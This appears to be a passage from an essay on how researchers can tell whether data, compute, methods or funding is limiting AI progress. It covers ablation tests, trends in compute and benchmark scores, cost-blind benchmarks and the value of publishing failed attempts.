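A limit binds in practice if increasing the quantity it restricts would improve results substantially and increasing the other inputs would not. Researchers can sometimes test this by changing that quantity. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, which shows that writing speed had been holding the debaters back. A laboratory could run a similar test for text by training two otherwise identical models, one on all its text and one on half. If the second is nearly as good, the laboratory isn't short of text yet, however much text exists in total.

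Outsiders can't run that experiment, so they have to compare trends. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by 14 points a year, while the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If computation kept growing at that pace and the index rose by only 4 or 5 points a year, at several laboratories and for more than a year, that would be good evidence of a limit on what present methods can do with computation. A slowdown at one laboratory wouldn't be enough, as GPT-4.5 shows. If computation and the index slowed together, a shortage of money, chips or electricity would be the likelier cause.

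Tests also need to record what each result cost. Ord notes that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost can keep rising because developers spend more on inference. He adds that reinforcement learning improves only abilities that developers can check and choose to train, and that benchmarks now overstate progress elsewhere because they mostly measure those abilities. A limit could therefore hold back AI in medicine or management while its mathematics scores keep rising.

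Reports of failed attempts would help too. If several well-funded groups try different ways around the same limit and all fail for the same reason, the obstacle may be a more general limit that nobody has derived, as it was for Herbert. Laboratories seldom publish such failures, so their competitors often can't tell whether others have already tried and abandoned an approach.
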